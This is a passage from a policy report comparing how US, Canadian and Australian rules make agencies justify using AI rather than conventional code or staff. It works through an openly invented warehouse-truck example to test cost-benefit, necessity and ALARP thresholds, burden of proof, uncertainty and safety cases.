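That is simple to administer and puts the work on the supplier, which has the evidence. But the charge is the same whether or not the customer needs a learned component. A warehouse where a scanner would work perfectly well can still have the camera by paying the same charge as a warehouse that only a camera can protect. The charge also falls most heavily on small suppliers, whose products are not necessarily less safe.

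How many products this affects depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted. The term could cover any component whose behaviour comes from training, or only components that keep learning in use. Under the narrower interpretation, the supplier of a camera with frozen weights could argue that the camera belongs on the less strict list with the scanner.

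## Government rules on its own use of AI: the questions asked and the answers given

A government agency that uses AI is a deployer, and some governments now make their agencies explain in writing why they want to use it. The rules differ mainly in what an agency has to compare the AI with. Canada also publishes its departments' explanations of why they automated a task.

### Two American memoranda

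In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, published *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. It required agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI that could affect people's safety or rights. They had to set out the expected benefit, preferably as something they could measure later, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to life. If an agency could not quantify the benefit, it was supposed to show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies".

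The term "alternative strategies" covers conventional code, people, and changes that need no software. But only agencies without figures for AI's expected benefit had to make the comparison. An agency that expected AI to cut waiting times by 20% did not have to find out whether a simpler program would cut them by 25%. This seems backwards, because an agency that can measure the benefit of AI can usually measure the benefit of the alternatives too.

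M-24-10 also told agencies not to use AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, and a reviewer who had not worked directly on the system had to check this. The test compared the AI's benefits only with its own risks, so a camera network could pass while detecting fewer people than a scanner, provided it did much more good than harm.

In April 2025 the new administration replaced the memorandum with another, M-25-21, and dropped both tests. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, health or safety. The agency must describe the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Agencies must also stop using high-impact AI if they cannot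 adequately reduce its risks.

In one respect the new rule is stricter than the old one, because agencies have to make the comparison whether or not they have figures. Its weakness is that the baseline is whatever the agency does now. Suppose a federal warehouse wants a truck that relies on a camera network to stop for people. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact if it controls the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure someone, so the warehouse would need an assessment. If it now uses forklifts with drivers, it would compare the network with the drivers and never have to mention a scanner. If it already has trucks with scanners, it would have to compare the network with conventional code. An agency can also make its case more easily if its existing process is bad.

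The scanner would need no assessment, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from rules that people have defined. The memorandum therefore requires a comparison only when an agency uses AI, so an agency that replaced a good neural network with a poor set of written rules would not have to compare the two.

Vought also wants agencies' internal policies to favour models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". Like Rudin's preference for interpretable models, this does not require an agency to consider conventional code.

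### What Canada and Australia ask

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department reduces it. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements on matters such as peer review and human involvement. The department completes the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final version.

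One question is whether the department has considered "alternative non-automated processes". If it has, it must explain why it preferred automation. A department choosing between a neural network and twenty written rules could answer both questions fully by explaining that people would be too slow, without mentioning the rules.

The gap arises because the Canadian rules cover all automated decision systems, including those that follow written rules. The question is therefore about whether to automate, not how. The broad scope has an advantage, since a Canadian scheme like Australia's Robodebt would need an assessment even though it contained no learned component, whereas M-25-21 would not cover it.

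Written rules are also a realistic option for Canadian departments. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the immigration department fully automates approvals for some types of application, using rules its officers developed.

*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a revision of the form's wording, comes closer to addressing the choice between learned components and conventional code. Departments state whether the algorithm follows rules that people developed or patterns that a model found in data, then describe the model and explain why they chose it. In that explanation, a careful department could compare its model with written rules, but it could equally compare one neural network with another. The current tool has the same 13 sections as this revision.

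The revision also has departments report how well they currently perform against their targets and how they expect the system to change that. This makes the existing process a much more useful baseline, since a reader can later check whether performance improved. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), included a question about whether the system's effectiveness exceeded its potential impacts, similar to the American test of benefits against risks, but the 2025 wording omits that question.

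Australia's question is broader. *Purpose and expected benefits*, guidance for the Australian government's impact assessment tool, has agencies first describe the problem without mentioning their planned solution or use of AI. Its example is an agency that receives too many public submissions to engage with them in detail. Agencies then outline non-AI alternatives, which may be "cheaper, safer or more reliable", according to the guidance. For the submissions, these might include more staff, a keyword search, or an online form where people sort their own comments by topic.

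It helps that the Australian instructions put the problem first, because an agency that follows them cannot define its problem as a lack of AI. By contrast, the American review of Toledo's airport and the cyber-security agencies' example of a generator both started from a goal that already included the preferred solution.

An agency can still answer the Australian question easily, because it only has to outline the alternatives "briefly". Two sentences might be enough. The agency is supposed to consider the alternatives again when it describes the expected benefits, but the guidance links this mainly to qualitative analysis, much as M-24-10 did. This part of the guidance also contains no instruction to choose an alternative that turns out to be better.

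NIST's voluntary risk framework, which is under revision, also advises organisations to take viable non-AI alternatives into account when deciding what resources they need to manage AI risks. This is useful, but an organisation can adopt the framework without writing down a comparison that others could check.

The differences are easiest to see if each rule is applied to the warehouse truck.

| Rule | What the agency compares AI with | Would the warehouse have to consider a scanner? |
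|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced in 2025) | Alternative strategies, if it cannot quantify the benefit | Only if it had no figures |
| M-25-21 | Existing agency processes | Only if it already used one |
| Canada's assessment | Non-automated processes | No, and the truck makes no administrative decisions, so it is outside the rules |
| Australia's tool | Non-AI alternatives | Probably, but briefly |
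| NIST's framework | Viable non-AI alternatives | Only if it chose to follow the framework |

### A completed Canadian form

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts claims for Employment Insurance, the benefit for people who have lost their jobs. The system is administrative rather than safety-relevant, since its mistakes cost people money but do not physically injure them. The form shows how little a department can write and still complete the assessment, though a single form cannot show how Canadian departments usually answer.

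The department recalculates a claim when new information arrives. This has produced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each old claim, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims with no predicted change, and officers can concentrate on the others.

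On the form, the department answered "Yes" to the question about non-automated alternatives but did not name any. It said it preferred automation because the model would reduce the backlog, ease officers' workload and let them concentrate on the cases with the most impact.

The department used the same paragraph seven times in the form. It appears in the project description and in the answers about public benefits, expected improvements and the preference for automation. The department also used it once to explain why the effects on claimants would be brief and reversible, and twice to explain why there would be little or no impact on their rights, dignity or privacy. It used a different paragraph, about reducing the backlog of claims, to explain why the system would hardly affect both people's health and the environment.

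The paragraph reasonably answers the question about public benefits, but it does not explain the preference for automation, because temporary staff would also reduce the backlog. A useful answer would have estimated how many officers the department needed to clear the backlog, how long they would take and what they would cost.

Conventional code might also have been an option. The department said the system would make no decisions requiring judgement or discretion, which suggests that explicit rules could cover at least part of the task. A program could perhaps apply the benefit rules to the new information and close the file if the result was the same. This may not work for good reasons, such as contradictory records that an officer needs to resolve. But the form contained no question about conventional code, and the department did not address it unprompted.

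### The trade-off the department did not report

The form also has a question about trade-offs between the interests of claimants and the aims of the programme, and the department answered that there were none. But in another answer it described the worst case, in which someone is entitled to a higher benefit but the model predicts no change. The department would then close the claim and the person would not get the extra money, unless a random spot check caught the mistake or the person asked about the file. The department is making a trade-off by accepting some of these mistakes to get through the backlog faster.

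It is hard to tell how many such mistakes to expect. The department reported a 90% success rate at recognising claims whose benefits would stay the same. This could mean that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" really need no change. In that case, 10,000 of every 100,000 claims closed on that basis would have the wrong benefit rate, some too high and some too low. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, in which case the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

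The model may still have been a good choice, because a claim that sits in a queue for years also leaves an underpaid person without the money. The department could have argued that the model would find most underpaid people sooner, but miss a few who would otherwise have been found after a long wait. That would have been a good justification, and it would have taken only a few sentences and two or three figures.

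The scoring gave the department no reason to write a comparison of the random forest with officers and written rules. Points on this part of the form measure risk, so a low score is good. The department's "Yes" about alternatives added no points, and the form did not score the explanation that followed, so a detailed comparison would have earned the same score as the pasted paragraph.

The department's total of 30 points put the system at the lowest impact level, where the Canadian rules require no peer review, so no outside expert had to read the answers. The department said the model would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but answered elsewhere that it could not produce reasons for its decisions. A reviewer would probably have asked how both could be true.

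### Why Canada chose questions over a requirement

Canadian officials had noticed the lack of justifications before these questions existed. The staff paper *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, found that departments did not have to explain why they had chosen to use AI. They could tick a motive such as lower costs, but did not have to show that automation was necessary. The paper, which does not represent the government's official view, warns that agencies had not always adopted AI to meet a clear need. According to a briefing it cites, around 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20.

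Bitar and colleagues preferred to add questions rather than create a separate requirement, because they thought general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently. Their concern is fair, since a border agency and a benefits office use automation for very different purposes, and a single test of necessity might suit neither. But a department can hardly fail a question that has no criteria for a good answer. The Treasury Board could have required each department to name at least one alternative and estimate its performance. An official could check whether the department had done this without deciding which option was better.

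Their draft questions referred to "manual processes", later changed to "non-automated processes", so the questions left out conventional code from the start. Another draft question would have required departments to explain why they expected the system to be as effective as they claimed. Employment and Social Development Canada completed a version without that question, and selected "Very effective" without having to give a reason. The 2025 wording adds a space for departments to give their reason.

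A separate Canadian guideline, which the staff paper quotes, recommends using "the simplest model" that provides the required performance, accuracy, interpretability and lack of bias. A department that followed it would probably have tried a single decision tree or a short list of rules before combining many trees. The results would have provided much of the comparison missing from the Employment Insurance form, although the form did not require them.

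### Whether other agencies give better answers

The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists assessments of systems for veterans' disability benefits, refugee sponsorship, proof of vaccination and a border app that involves facial recognition. Some of these departments may have written much better answers. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the published forms name a specific alternative and give any evidence about it. Reading only the forms that attracted attention would give a misleading sample, as it does with hybrid designs.

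The immigration department, IRCC, would be a good place to start, because it has automated approvals using rules written by officers and is well placed to explain when such rules are enough. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers a system that sorts work permit applications and can find applicants eligible. The department used the same version of the form, so it faced the same questions about alternatives.

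Transport Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024) covers a programme closer to a safety-relevant function, which assesses the risk of cargo before anyone loads it onto a plane bound for Canada. The question about non-automated processes seems particularly unhelpful here. Comparing software with staff who read every cargo record would be less informative than comparing a learned model with written rules, such as one that flags every first-time shipper.

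American agencies publish different information. M-25-21 requires them to release summaries of their waivers, which let them skip one or more of the required safeguards, and of their determinations, which explain why a use that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact is not. For example, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that an agency whose hiring tool is presumed to be high-impact must document why the tool does not meet the definition, adopt the safeguards, or request a waiver.

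These documents are unlikely to contain better answers, because they address different questions. To grant a waiver, an agency's chief AI officer has to find that a safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A determination is about whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could justify both thoroughly without explaining why it used AI. A waiver can also cover the impact assessment, which contains the only comparison with existing processes that the memorandum requires.

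The grounds for waivers are also broad. The earlier memorandum had the same two grounds, and *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) already required agencies to report waivers under it. The General Services Administration's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) says the agency had not developed distinct criteria for granting waivers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes the 2025 approach as more flexible and agency-driven, so the quality of a justification probably depends even more on the agency that writes it.

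The reasons for using AI are more likely to be in the impact assessments. M-25-21 requires agencies to document these assessments and be ready to report on their safeguards to the Office of Management and Budget, but not to publish the assessments. Canada's answers are easier to criticise partly because Canada publishes them. The public would probably never see an American assessment that repeated the same paragraph seven times.

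## Setting the test: what is compared, who must prove it and how large a gain is enough

The Canadian department could use the same paragraph seven times because the form set no standard for a good answer. A rule-maker who wants a real test has to decide what triggers it, what the deployer compares and measures, who has to prove the case, how large a gain is enough and when to repeat the test. Adding figures to the warehouse truck example shows how much depends on these decisions.

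All the figures for the truck are invented. The warehouse's trucks encounter people a million times a year. A dangerous miss is an encounter in which a truck should stop for someone and doesn't. One dangerous miss in ten injures someone, and the warehouse values an injury at £300,000 on average, counting everything from a bruised foot to a death. Each dangerous miss therefore costs £30,000 on average.

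| | A: scanner | B: camera | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misses a year | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Expected injuries a year | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm a year | £30,000 | £600,000 | £90,000 |
| Yearly gain over A | – | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| Gain minus added harm | – | £30,000 | £340,000 |

The gains, after subtracting the cost of the equipment, come from moving more goods, because trucks with cameras make fewer needless stops. Option C misses more people than the scanner alone because its stop zones are smaller. The camera usually slows the truck early, so the scanner needs less room to stop it. When the camera fails to detect someone, the truck arrives at full speed and the smaller zone is sometimes too short.

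### What triggers the test

The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to justify using AI, but its definition of an AI system could be used to trigger such a requirement. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* gives that definition as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system "may" adapt after deployment, so a network with frozen weights counts too. That avoids the argument over the term "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation.

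Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that, under the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This exclusion fits the scanner's stop rule but not the camera's network, which option C also contains.

Other systems are harder to place. Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) system definition* (2025) lists examples that the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition, including spreadsheets, chess programs that only search through possible moves, and simple predictors based on averages. Some of those predictors take their behaviour from data. The preamble also counts logic-based and knowledge-based systems as AI, although people may have written every rule in them. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025)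 criticises the examples for having no obvious underlying logic. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* leaves room to change them.

The phrase "solely by natural persons" is a problem now that AI writes so much code. If an AI wrote the scanner's stop rule, the exclusion might not apply, even if the code were identical to what a programmer would have written. A regulator could answer that the code still doesn't infer anything, but the wording should be clear enough that nobody needs legal advice to settle the question. A trigger based on how the component gets its behaviour would avoid the problem, both here and in the IEC 61508 entry.

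The definition alone would also cover far too much. According to the Commission's text, which Backer (2025) reproduces, "the vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the requirements also depend on risk. A duty to justify needs a similar second condition, and a reasonable one is that the component's output can change whether the safety function works. This would exclude a network that counts pallets but include the camera in option C, because the smaller stop zones rely on that camera.

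### How the deployer states the function

Suppose the rule prefers any adequate conventional method. The warehouse specifies that its trucks must stop for people, with no more than five dangerous misses per million encounters. Options A and C both meet that limit, but only A, the scanner alone, is purely conventional, so the warehouse has to use it.

Now suppose the warehouse operator requires the trucks to stop for people and also move 1,000 pallets a shift. If trucks with only a scanner move 900, the scanner is no longer adequate and the rule allows a learned component, even though the trucks, aisles and people are the same. Agencies can rule out alternatives in the same way when they write the statement of purpose for an environmental review.

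Throughput is a legitimate aim, but including it in the function makes it a requirement, which no amount of added safety can outweigh. If throughput counts as a benefit instead, the deployer can still claim it but has to weigh it against the injuries. A rule-maker could therefore require deployers to state the function as a safety limit and list everything else among the benefits. Ideally, the limit would come from a standard for that kind of machine, because a warehouse that could choose its own might pick 25 misses per million, which the camera alone would meet.

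### Which alternatives count

If the warehouse compares the camera only with the scanner, the camera passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. It brings in £600,000 a year and adds £570,000 of expected harm, which leaves £30,000. But the camera is £310,000 worse than option C. A rule that required comparison with only "a conventional alternative" would therefore allow the camera without showing that a much better option was on sale.

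Under *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide from the UK nuclear regulator, ONR, to keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, operators should document every option they considered, including partial options and combinations, and start from the safest. The table for the truck leaves out one combination, in which the warehouse adds the camera and keeps the scanner's stop zones at full size. That version should miss no more people than the scanner alone, but it would give up some of option C's extra throughput. The zones could also be any size in between, so A and C are two points on a scale.

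The list of alternatives needs a limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns its inspectors in its *ALARP "at a glance"* against demanding every measure anyone could think of, however theoretical. A workable minimum for the truck might be the best conventional product on sale, the best hybrid, and any change to the building that would keep people out of the truck's way. ONR lets the depth of the exercise vary with the risk, and a deployer with one slow truck could reasonably do much less than one with a hundred fast ones.

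### What gets measured

The table counts dangerous misses and converts them to money, and both steps involve assumptions that can change the result.

The calculation assumes that one miss in ten injures someone whichever option the warehouse chooses. That may favour the camera. If the camera works alone and misses someone, nothing else stops the truck, whereas a scanner with a slightly short zone will at least have started braking it. If one in five of the camera's misses caused an injury, its expected harm would double to £1.2 million, making it the worse option by £570,000. A deployer who measured only detection rates would not notice this.

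Needless stops should count in the safety comparison as well as in the throughput figures, because a truck that brakes hard for a patch of dust may shed its load. ONR tells operators to consider whether a protective measure can create risks of its own, for example by activating when it shouldn't.

The value placed on an injury matters even more. If an injury is valued at £100,000 instead of £300,000, the camera's gain minus its added harm is £410,000 and option C's is £380,000, so the camera comes out ahead by £30,000. No test in the warehouse could settle which value is right. If a rule-maker lets the deployer choose the value, the deployer can determine which option comes out ahead.

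### Who has to prove it

Suppose the camera's supplier ran a million independent test encounters and counted 20 misses. The true rate could easily be higher or lower; the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 31 misses per million.

If the deployer has to prove that the camera is good enough, a strict regulator will use the top of that range. At 31 misses, the camera adds about £900,000 of harm compared with the scanner and fails the cost-benefit test by about £300,000. If an objector has to prove that the camera is not good enough, the regulator will use the bottom of the range. At 12 misses, the camera passes by about £270,000. Shifting the burden of proof therefore changes the result by more than half a million pounds a year, even with the same test results.

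For hazardous industrial sites, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* calls for "cautious best estimates" of risk and realistic costs. It says that when the uncertainty is large, inspectors should favour measures that look reasonable at first sight.

British law requires an organisation that creates a risk to adopt a measure that would reduce it, unless the organisation can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An organisation that chooses the more dangerous option therefore has to justify it, whichever technology it uses. In the invented figures, the camera is the more dangerous option, so a warehouse that chose it would have to justify that choice. If a better network missed fewer people than the scanner, a warehouse that kept the scanner would have to explain why. HSE expects operators of hazardous sites to adopt new technology unless they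 can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally".

A duty that applied only to learned components would lose this symmetry. Its supporters could argue that the evidence about a network is weaker and goes out of date faster. But a range of 12 to 31 already reflects some of that weakness. A regulator who uses the top of the range and also demands a larger gain because the component is learned may be counting the same doubt twice.

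The warehouse operator also has to supply some of the proof, because only the operator can show that its trucks encounter people a million times a year rather than five million.

### How large a gain is enough

The simplest threshold is a rule of no added risk. The camera fails it badly, and option C fails it by two misses a year. Those two misses cause an expected 0.2 injuries a year, or one every five years. Rejecting option C to prevent them would lose the warehouse £400,000 a year, or £2 million per injury avoided. Some people would consider that a fair price, but the same money might prevent more injuries if spent on better lighting or separate walkways.

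A cost-benefit threshold approves any option whose gain exceeds its added harm. Under this rule, the warehouse could adopt the camera, with a surplus of £30,000, if nobody mentioned option C.

The necessity test permits a measure only if no less harmful one would achieve the aim equally well, so the result depends on how the aim is defined. If the aim is to stop for people, the warehouse must use the scanner. If the aim is the full £600,000 of extra throughput, the camera passes, because option C achieves only two-thirds of it. Under this second aim, the most profitable option would pass even if an alternative were far safer and only slightly less profitable.

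ALARP is less strict than a rule of no added risk but stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse the measure only by showing that this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

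UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, writes the test as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if:

costs / benefits > disproportion factor

In an ordinary cost-benefit test the factor is 1. Under ALARP it is higher, but no court has fixed a number. HSE's rules of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station were a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For hazardous sites, HSE's inspectors use at least 1, and possibly 2, where the risk is close to what people accept in daily life, and at least 10 where it is close to intolerable. These figures are only a guide for a warehouse, which is neither a nuclear power station nor a chemical works.

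ONR allows lost profit to count as part of the sacrifice, so the throughput the warehouse gives up counts too. It does not allow a company to argue that it can't afford the measure.

Moving from the camera to option C gives up £200,000 a year and averts £510,000 of harm, a ratio of about 0.4. The warehouse must make this move, as it would under an ordinary cost-benefit test. Moving from option C to using only the scanner gives up another £400,000 to avert £60,000 of harm, a ratio of about 6.7. The warehouse can therefore stop at option C if the factor is 3, but must use only the scanner if the factor is 10.

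| Test | Result for the truck |
|---|---|
| Gain exceeds added harm, compared with A only | B passes |
| Largest gain after subtracting harm | C |
| No added risk | A |
| Any adequate conventional method first | A, unless the stated function includes throughput |
| No less harmful method achieves the aim equally well | A or B, depending on the aim |
| ALARP with a factor of 3 | C |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | A |

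### Two complications with ALARP

HSE tells inspectors to evaluate every option against the same baseline. If that baseline is the camera, the scanner costs £600,000 in lost gains and averts £570,000 of harm, a ratio of 1.05. That is not grossly disproportionate, and the scanner is also the safest option. Read literally, the instruction would therefore make the warehouse use the scanner alone, whereas comparing the options one step at a time led to option C. The stepwise comparison seems better, because it counts only the harm the scanner would avert beyond what option C already averts. But an inspector could defend either calculation from the guidance.

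The other complication is that most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors look for relevant good practice, meaning the controls the regulator has accepted as sufficient in similar cases. An employer who wants to do something different must show that it is at least as effective. If HSE regarded a scanner with full-size zones as good practice for warehouse trucks, option C would fail, since it misses three people where the scanner misses one. HSE also says employers cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against existing good practice.

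Good practice isn't law, however, and ONR states that operators may depart from it if they can show by other means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR repeated this in a separate policy published in 2026. For a new technology, good practice is usually just a starting point. A supplier of hybrid trucks would have to justify the design from first principles, probably several times, before inspectors accepted it as normal.

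### Whether gross disproportion will survive

Much of HSE's published guidance is old. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, and called the earlier versions historical.

Judges have doubts about the gross disproportion test too. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered what "reasonably practicable" requires of employers. SHP, a British safety magazine, reports that Lord Mance criticised the test in the lead judgment, and *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes the words "an unjustified gloss". The statute requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable and doesn't mention gross disproportion. Nail's law firm had lobbied for a change, and in November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation used nearly the same wording as the firm when it recommended asking what is proportionate,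 without "grossly".

The UK government's reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promises something slightly different. It says ministers will define gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers, and that they planned to finish before the end of 2026. Wangmo reported in September that a think tank had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

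The United States may go further, with a proposal to drop a similar standard that requires nuclear companies to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). One radiation specialist told Brumfiel that the standard had led to increasingly strict measures and that "reasonable" was ambiguous.

For the truck, the change would matter most if option C didn't exist. Choosing the scanner over the camera costs £600,000 and averts £570,000 of harm. Under gross disproportion, the warehouse would have to use the scanner. If "proportionate" meant only that costs should not exceed benefits, it could use the camera and accept nearly two more injuries a year. With option C on sale, the camera fails both versions of the test.

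A rule-maker could use a disproportion factor without the disputed words. For instance, the rule could allow a deployer to accept extra risk only if the gain is at least three times the added harm. Option C would pass and the camera would not. The number would be arbitrary, but deployers could at least predict the result.

### When the camera's miss rate is uncertain

HSE advises anyone who relies on a cost-benefit analysis to check whether varying the assumptions changes the answer, particularly if the analysis is meant to show that a further measure is unnecessary. It warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

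The table varies only the camera's miss rate. In reality, a worse network would also make option C, which uses the same network, somewhat worse.

| Camera's dangerous misses per million | Largest gain after subtracting harm | ALARP with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.2 | B | B allowed |
| 5.2 to 9.7 | B | C required |
| 9.7 to 21 | C, with B ahead of A | C required |
| Above 21 | C, with B behind A | C required |

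At the first boundary, giving up £200,000 averts a third of that amount in harm. At 9.7 misses, it averts the full £200,000 in harm. At 21 misses, the camera's added harm equals its whole gain over the scanner.

The supplier's test of a million encounters put the rate between about 12 and 31. Option C is the best option throughout that range, so the warehouse can choose it over the camera with some confidence. The test cannot show whether the camera is better than the scanner, because 21 lies in the middle of the range, but the warehouse needs to know that only if it can't buy option C.

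A smaller test would leave the warehouse much less certain of the miss rate. If the supplier had run only 100,000 encounters and counted two misses, the best estimate would still be 20 per million, but the range would run from about 2 to about 72, which covers every row of the table. The camera alone would miss fewer people than option C at the bottom of that range and cause over £2 million of harm a year at the top. Even 30,000 trials with no misses would only rule out miss rates above 100 per million, a rate that would still cause £3 million of harm a year.

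More testing is worthwhile only if it could change the choice. The ranking between the camera and option C changes at 9.7 misses, so a supplier whose network probably misses about eight has good reason to test further, while one whose network probably misses 40 would do better to improve it. A regulator could use the same reasoning to decide when to stop asking for evidence. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) reports that nuclear companies often find it hard to know when "enough evidence is enough". For the truck, the evidence is enough once the plausible range of misses no longer includes a number at which the choice would change.

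### Who gains and who gets hurt

The camera's £30,000 surplus over the scanner combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The warehouse gains £600,000 a year, and its workers suffer 1.9 more injuries. If the warehouse had to pay £300,000 for each injury, it would keep only the surplus. If insurers, the health service and the injured people bear most of the cost, the warehouse keeps nearly all of the £600,000, and the camera looks far more attractive to the people choosing it.

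Compensation would not fully solve this, because someone with a crushed foot might not have agreed to the exchange at any price. That is one argument for a rule of no added risk. ALARP deals with the imbalance more loosely, by requiring the employer to spend more than a pound to avert a pound of harm to someone else.

Averages can also hide which workers get hurt. Suppose ten wheelchair users each encounter a truck 1,000 times a year, and together they account for 1% of all encounters but half of the camera's 20 misses. Each would then face one dangerous miss a year and about a 10% chance of an injury. For everyone else, there would be about one miss in 99,000 encounters. The camera's totals would still be 20 misses and £600,000 of harm, so it would still pass the comparison with the scanner.

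British guidance addresses some of this. HSE wants employers to consider the risk to the most exposed people as well as the total risk, and to count any new risk that a measure shifts to someone else. The higher the risk to those most exposed, the more disproportionate a measure's cost must be before an employer may refuse it. If most of option C's three misses involved the same ten people, an inspector could reasonably use a disproportion factor close to 10, and the warehouse would have to return to the scanner. A rule for learned components could directly require the deployer to show that no identifiable group is worse off than with the conventional option.

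Under ALARP, only the risks and sacrifices of the employer's own business count, according to the UK government's principles for the nuclear industry. If faster trucks made deliveries cheaper, the savings to the warehouse's customers would not count towards the gain. This limit keeps the calculation manageable and prevents a deployer from using large, vague public benefits to outweigh injuries to a few workers. But it could also rule out a device that would help many people, which is why the government wants to let ONR consider climate and economic growth in its decisions.

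### When to look again

Employers have to keep their risks under review as technology and knowledge change, but HSE says this does not mean they must continually raise standards. They have to adopt a better device only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and it may not be reasonable to upgrade older equipment to the standard of new equipment.

Suppose the warehouse has already bought cameras, and replacing them with option C would cost an extra £250,000 a year for as long as the equipment lasts. Switching would now give up £450,000 a year to avert £510,000 of harm, so the warehouse would still have to switch. With a factor of 3, the extra cost would have to exceed £1.33 million a year before the warehouse could keep the cameras.

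Retraining is one reason to repeat the comparison. If a new version of the network cut the camera's misses from 20 to 10, option C's lead would shrink from £310,000 to £10,000. With nine misses, the camera would lead on a cost-benefit test, although ALARP with a factor of 3 would still require option C. The supplier would need fresh tests to show whether the new version had fewer than 10 misses.

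The conventional option can also improve. Suppose a new scanner lets trucks move enough extra goods to be worth £350,000 a year and still misses only one person in a million. Replacing option C with that scanner would give up £50,000 and prevent £60,000 of harm. Option C would no longer be justified, even though it had not changed, much as happened with the ACAS Xu hybrid. Only a review on a fixed date, like those under REACH, would reveal this.

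Moving in the other direction is harder. A new warehouse could choose option C under ALARP with a factor of 3, but an otherwise identical one that already had scanners might have to keep them. Switching would relax its protection, which HSE's guidance for hazardous sites treats as exceptional. HSE's general guidance is more lenient and lets an employer drop from a higher standard it set for itself to one that inspectors accept as ALARP.

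## Recording the trade and checking the record

A warehouse that chooses option C accepts two more dangerous misses a year in exchange for £400,000. If one of its trucks later hits someone, investigators will want to know whether the warehouse weighed that exchange beforehand, and on what evidence. Engineers already have a format for this, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

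### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "option C misses no more than five people per million encounters in this warehouse". Evidence is whatever establishes facts, such as the supplier's test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

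The argument is the easiest part to leave out. If the supplier ran its test at other sites, the warehouse has to explain why the result should hold in its own aisles, for example because the lighting and clothing are similar and the network version is the same.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a safety case must specify the scope in which it is valid. For the truck, this scope would include its speed, its heaviest load and the aisles it uses. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends this kind of argument for machine learning because the rules that prescribe measures for each safety integrity level hardly suit machine learning.

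A safety case can show that option C is safe enough without mentioning the scanner. To record the trade, the warehouse must also claim that no safer option was available at a reasonable cost. That claim also requires evidence about the scanner, which a camera supplier has little reason to collect.

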